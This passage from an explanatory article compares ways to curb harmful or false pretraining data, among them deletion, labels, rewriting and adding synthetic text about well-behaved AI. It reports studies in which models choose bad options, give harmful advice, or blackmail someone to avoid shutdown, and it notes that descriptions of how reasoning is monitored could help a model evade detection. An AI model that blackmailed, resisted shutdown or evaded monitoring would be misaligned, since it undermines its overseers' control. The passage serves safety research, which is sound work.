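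Cui and colleagues count two operations per parameter for each token the grader processes, and six for each token of training. Their grader uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, so the cost of reading a token relative to training on it is

(2 × 3 billion) / (6 × 7.5 billion) = 13%

For a model with 100 billion parameters, it would be 1%. But the grader rates accuracy from the page alone, so it may give a fluent but false article a high grade.

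### When labels leak

Labelling a false document as false may not stop a model from believing it. When Slocum and colleagues added clear disclaimers to their false documents, the model could easily identify the documents as false if asked. Fine-tuning on them still made the model more likely to believe the claims, and the disclaimers noticeably weakened this effect only for egregious claims. The belief disappeared when the researchers told the model during training to pretend that the claims were true, perhaps because it learned them as part of a role rather than as facts.

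Some researchers have tried to confine bad behavior to a role of this kind. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), a model with 120 billion parameters was trained on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave badly only in a special mode, named by a new token. The researchers then fine-tuned it on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with a prompt that placed it in that mode. Outside the mode, it gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not been trained on those documents. The rate of other bad behavior was 17%, compared with 41%.

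However, prompts similar to the training prompt brought back some of the bad behavior even without the token, and the results did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model. Simply telling a model during fine-tuning to give harmful advice, then leaving out that instruction afterwards, worked at least as well.

Labelling also leaves the bad material in the model, and someone can get it out by prompting with the "bad" tag or a forum's address. A company can block the tag in its own chatbot but not in a model that others can download, so deletion is safer for dangerous knowledge such as the biology studied in *Deep Ignorance*.

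### Rewriting a bad page

Developers already rewrite web pages to raise a model's ability, but *Safety Pretraining* rewrites them to make it safer. Two classifiers gave each page a risk score from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher of the two. What happened next depended on the score:

- Pages with a score of 0 stayed as they were.
- A language model with 8 billion parameters rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3, adding context about why the material was sensitive. It used 12 different prompts, for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures.
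- Pages scoring 4 or 5 became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. The model then turned these conversations into articles with a moral lesson.

In one example, rewriting turned a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a child and a parent about racism. The new version explains far more than the original caption, but the excerpt in the paper leaves out the city, year and number of victims. Rewriting can therefore lose facts even when it improves the tone.

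Adding the rewritten pages to the safest text reduced compliance with harmful requests from 43.8% to 33.6%. The refusals brought it down to 25.1% and the moral lessons to 20.0%. Also scattering a warning tag through unsafe text during pretraining gave the lowest figure, about 8%. As the model generated text, software predicted how likely the tag was to come next in each possible continuation and dropped the half where it was most likely. Introducing the tag only in fine-tuning left compliance at about 30%.

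The models scored about as well on standard benchmarks as a model trained on unedited text. But rewriting alone lowered compliance by only about five points compared with that model. Most of the improvement came from the refusals, lessons and tags, and the refusals directly demonstrate the behavior that scores well on the test.

These tests also don't show that rewriting removes false beliefs. A model instructed to explain a danger has to detect it first, and it may miss the danger in a polite essay linking vaccines to autism. Plain paraphrasing isn't meant to correct claims, and Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds of planted claims favoring a brand remained after paraphrasing.

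Rewriting could make an undetected false claim more harmful. In Slocum's experiments, false claims had a wider effect when the documents supporting them were more varied. A rewriting system that turned the retired nurse's essay into a podcast, a lecture and a set of questions would add that variety, and might remove the signs that the claim came from a fringe source. This is an inference from two separate experiments, but it is a good reason to check a page's claims before rewriting it.

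### Adding good text: the case of misbehaving AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tests rebalancing on an unusual kind of bad text, writing about AIs that misbehave. Science fiction and safety research often describe AIs that lie, seek power or resist being switched off. The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis is that a model trained on this writing learns that AIs behave this way, and then does so itself when a prompt identifies it as an AI assistant. The text may be accurate and well-intentioned, so a filter for falsehood or abuse would not remove it.

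The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on its own corpus of about 550 billion tokens. One corpus was unfiltered. For another, they removed most discussion of AI with a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data, and repeated other documents to replace what they had removed. The last two were unfiltered but had about 1% synthetic text added, which showed AIs behaving badly in one corpus and well in the other.

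Each test question put the model in a situation, such as designing its own successor, and offered a good and a bad option. The synthetic documents covered situations from the questions based on articles, but not from those based on textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad option.

| Corpus | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
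| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then had the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added good examples. The model with extra bad examples also behaved better than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that seeing more of the bad behavior may have made that behavior easier to correct, as in the 4chan experiment.

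The researchers argue that adding good examples worked better than filtering because many of the new documents show an AI considering a harmful option and rejecting it. The filtered model had seen few such decisions of any kind. Combining the two methods gave similar results to adding examples alone. But the comparison was uneven, because the researchers wrote thousands of documents for each question in the first group, while the filter wasn't aimed at those questions. The result on the textbook questions is better evidence that the effect generalizes, though those were also two-option questions about a similar range of risks.

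The added text lowered average scores on seven ability benchmarks by two to four percentage points. Adding good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the models made bad choices 15.2% of the time with the late examples and 13.2% with examples throughout. A developer could therefore use this method on an existing base model. The method did not prevent the broader misbehavior that can follow from fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples.

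Removing the discussion of AI may also leave the model ignorant of the risks, which would make it less useful to a researcher trying to detect deception in AI systems, or to an official who asked what could go wrong with them. The filtered model's average benchmark score was only one point below the unfiltered model's, but none of the seven benchmarks focuses on AI risk. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that selective filtering could still be useful, for example to remove detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which might help a model avoid detection.

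### Does added text survive later training?

Anthropic uses a similar method on its commercial models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the company's written principles for its assistant, Claude, and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a test where an AI could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Anthropic has used these techniques with others on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so the added documents alone can't account for those models' safety.

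Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found the effect easy to override in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained models of up to about 110 billion parameters on documents about an imaginary shipping business, in which dispatchers either follow a charter of fair rules or maximize profit. They then trained the models on 8,192 practice examples where both approaches led to the same choice. When the two approaches later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read 190 million tokens about the charter.

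The researchers then changed 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, to favor profit. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change, though it still described and endorsed the rules in conversation. Documents about the rules were also a weak substitute for practice examples. They raised compliance only from 19% to 53% on two rules that the examples never covered.

These findings are compatible with the more encouraging ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, post-training mostly concerned other risks and seldom contradicted the added stories. Added text seems to have the most influence where later training gives no clear guidance. Baines's group also ran the reverse experiment. When 2% of the post-training examples favored the charter, a model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 46% of the time instead of 92%. A small amount of good post-training may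 counteract a large amount of bad text, at least in a simple game with invented rules.

For vaccine claims, rebalancing would mean adding accurate articles and rebuttals. As with planted text, a few documents would matter most for a newly invented claim, because little else in the corpus discusses it. For an old myth, the same few would barely change the proportion of accurate text, although clear rebuttals might still have an outsized effect.

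### Costs compared with deletion

The methods require different information in advance, which often matters more than their computing cost.

| Method | Main cost | Main side effect | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | classifying every page | lost knowledge and less practice at recognizing bad text | which pages are bad |
| Source labels | almost nothing | possibly weaker understanding of short prompts | where each page came from |
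| Quality labels | grading every page | bad text remains available on request | how good each page is |
| Rewriting | classifying pages and generating new text | lost details and polished errors | which pages are bad and what is wrong with them |
| Rebalancing | writing new documents | a possible small loss of ability | which subjects or behavior need correcting |

Rewriting takes the most computation per page, but it is practical for a large developer. By the counting rule Cui's team used, generating the 100 billion synthetic tokens for *Safety Pretraining* with an 8-billion-parameter model took about a quarter as much computation as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, rewriting the same share of the corpus with that 8-billion-parameter model would add less than 0.5% to the training computation.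 Neither figure includes reading the original pages or checking the results.

Deletion is still the simplest choice for pages with nothing worth keeping, such as gibberish from a crawler trap. For an antivaccine forum, a developer can label the source, which keeps the parents' useful posts about car seats and ear infections, and add accurate medical articles to counter the false claims. A fluent article that cites an invented vaccine trial is harder to deal with. If the site is unfamiliar and nobody knows that the trial is fictitious, a quality label may mark the article as good, a rewrite may preserve the claim, and the developer has no reason to add a rebuttal.
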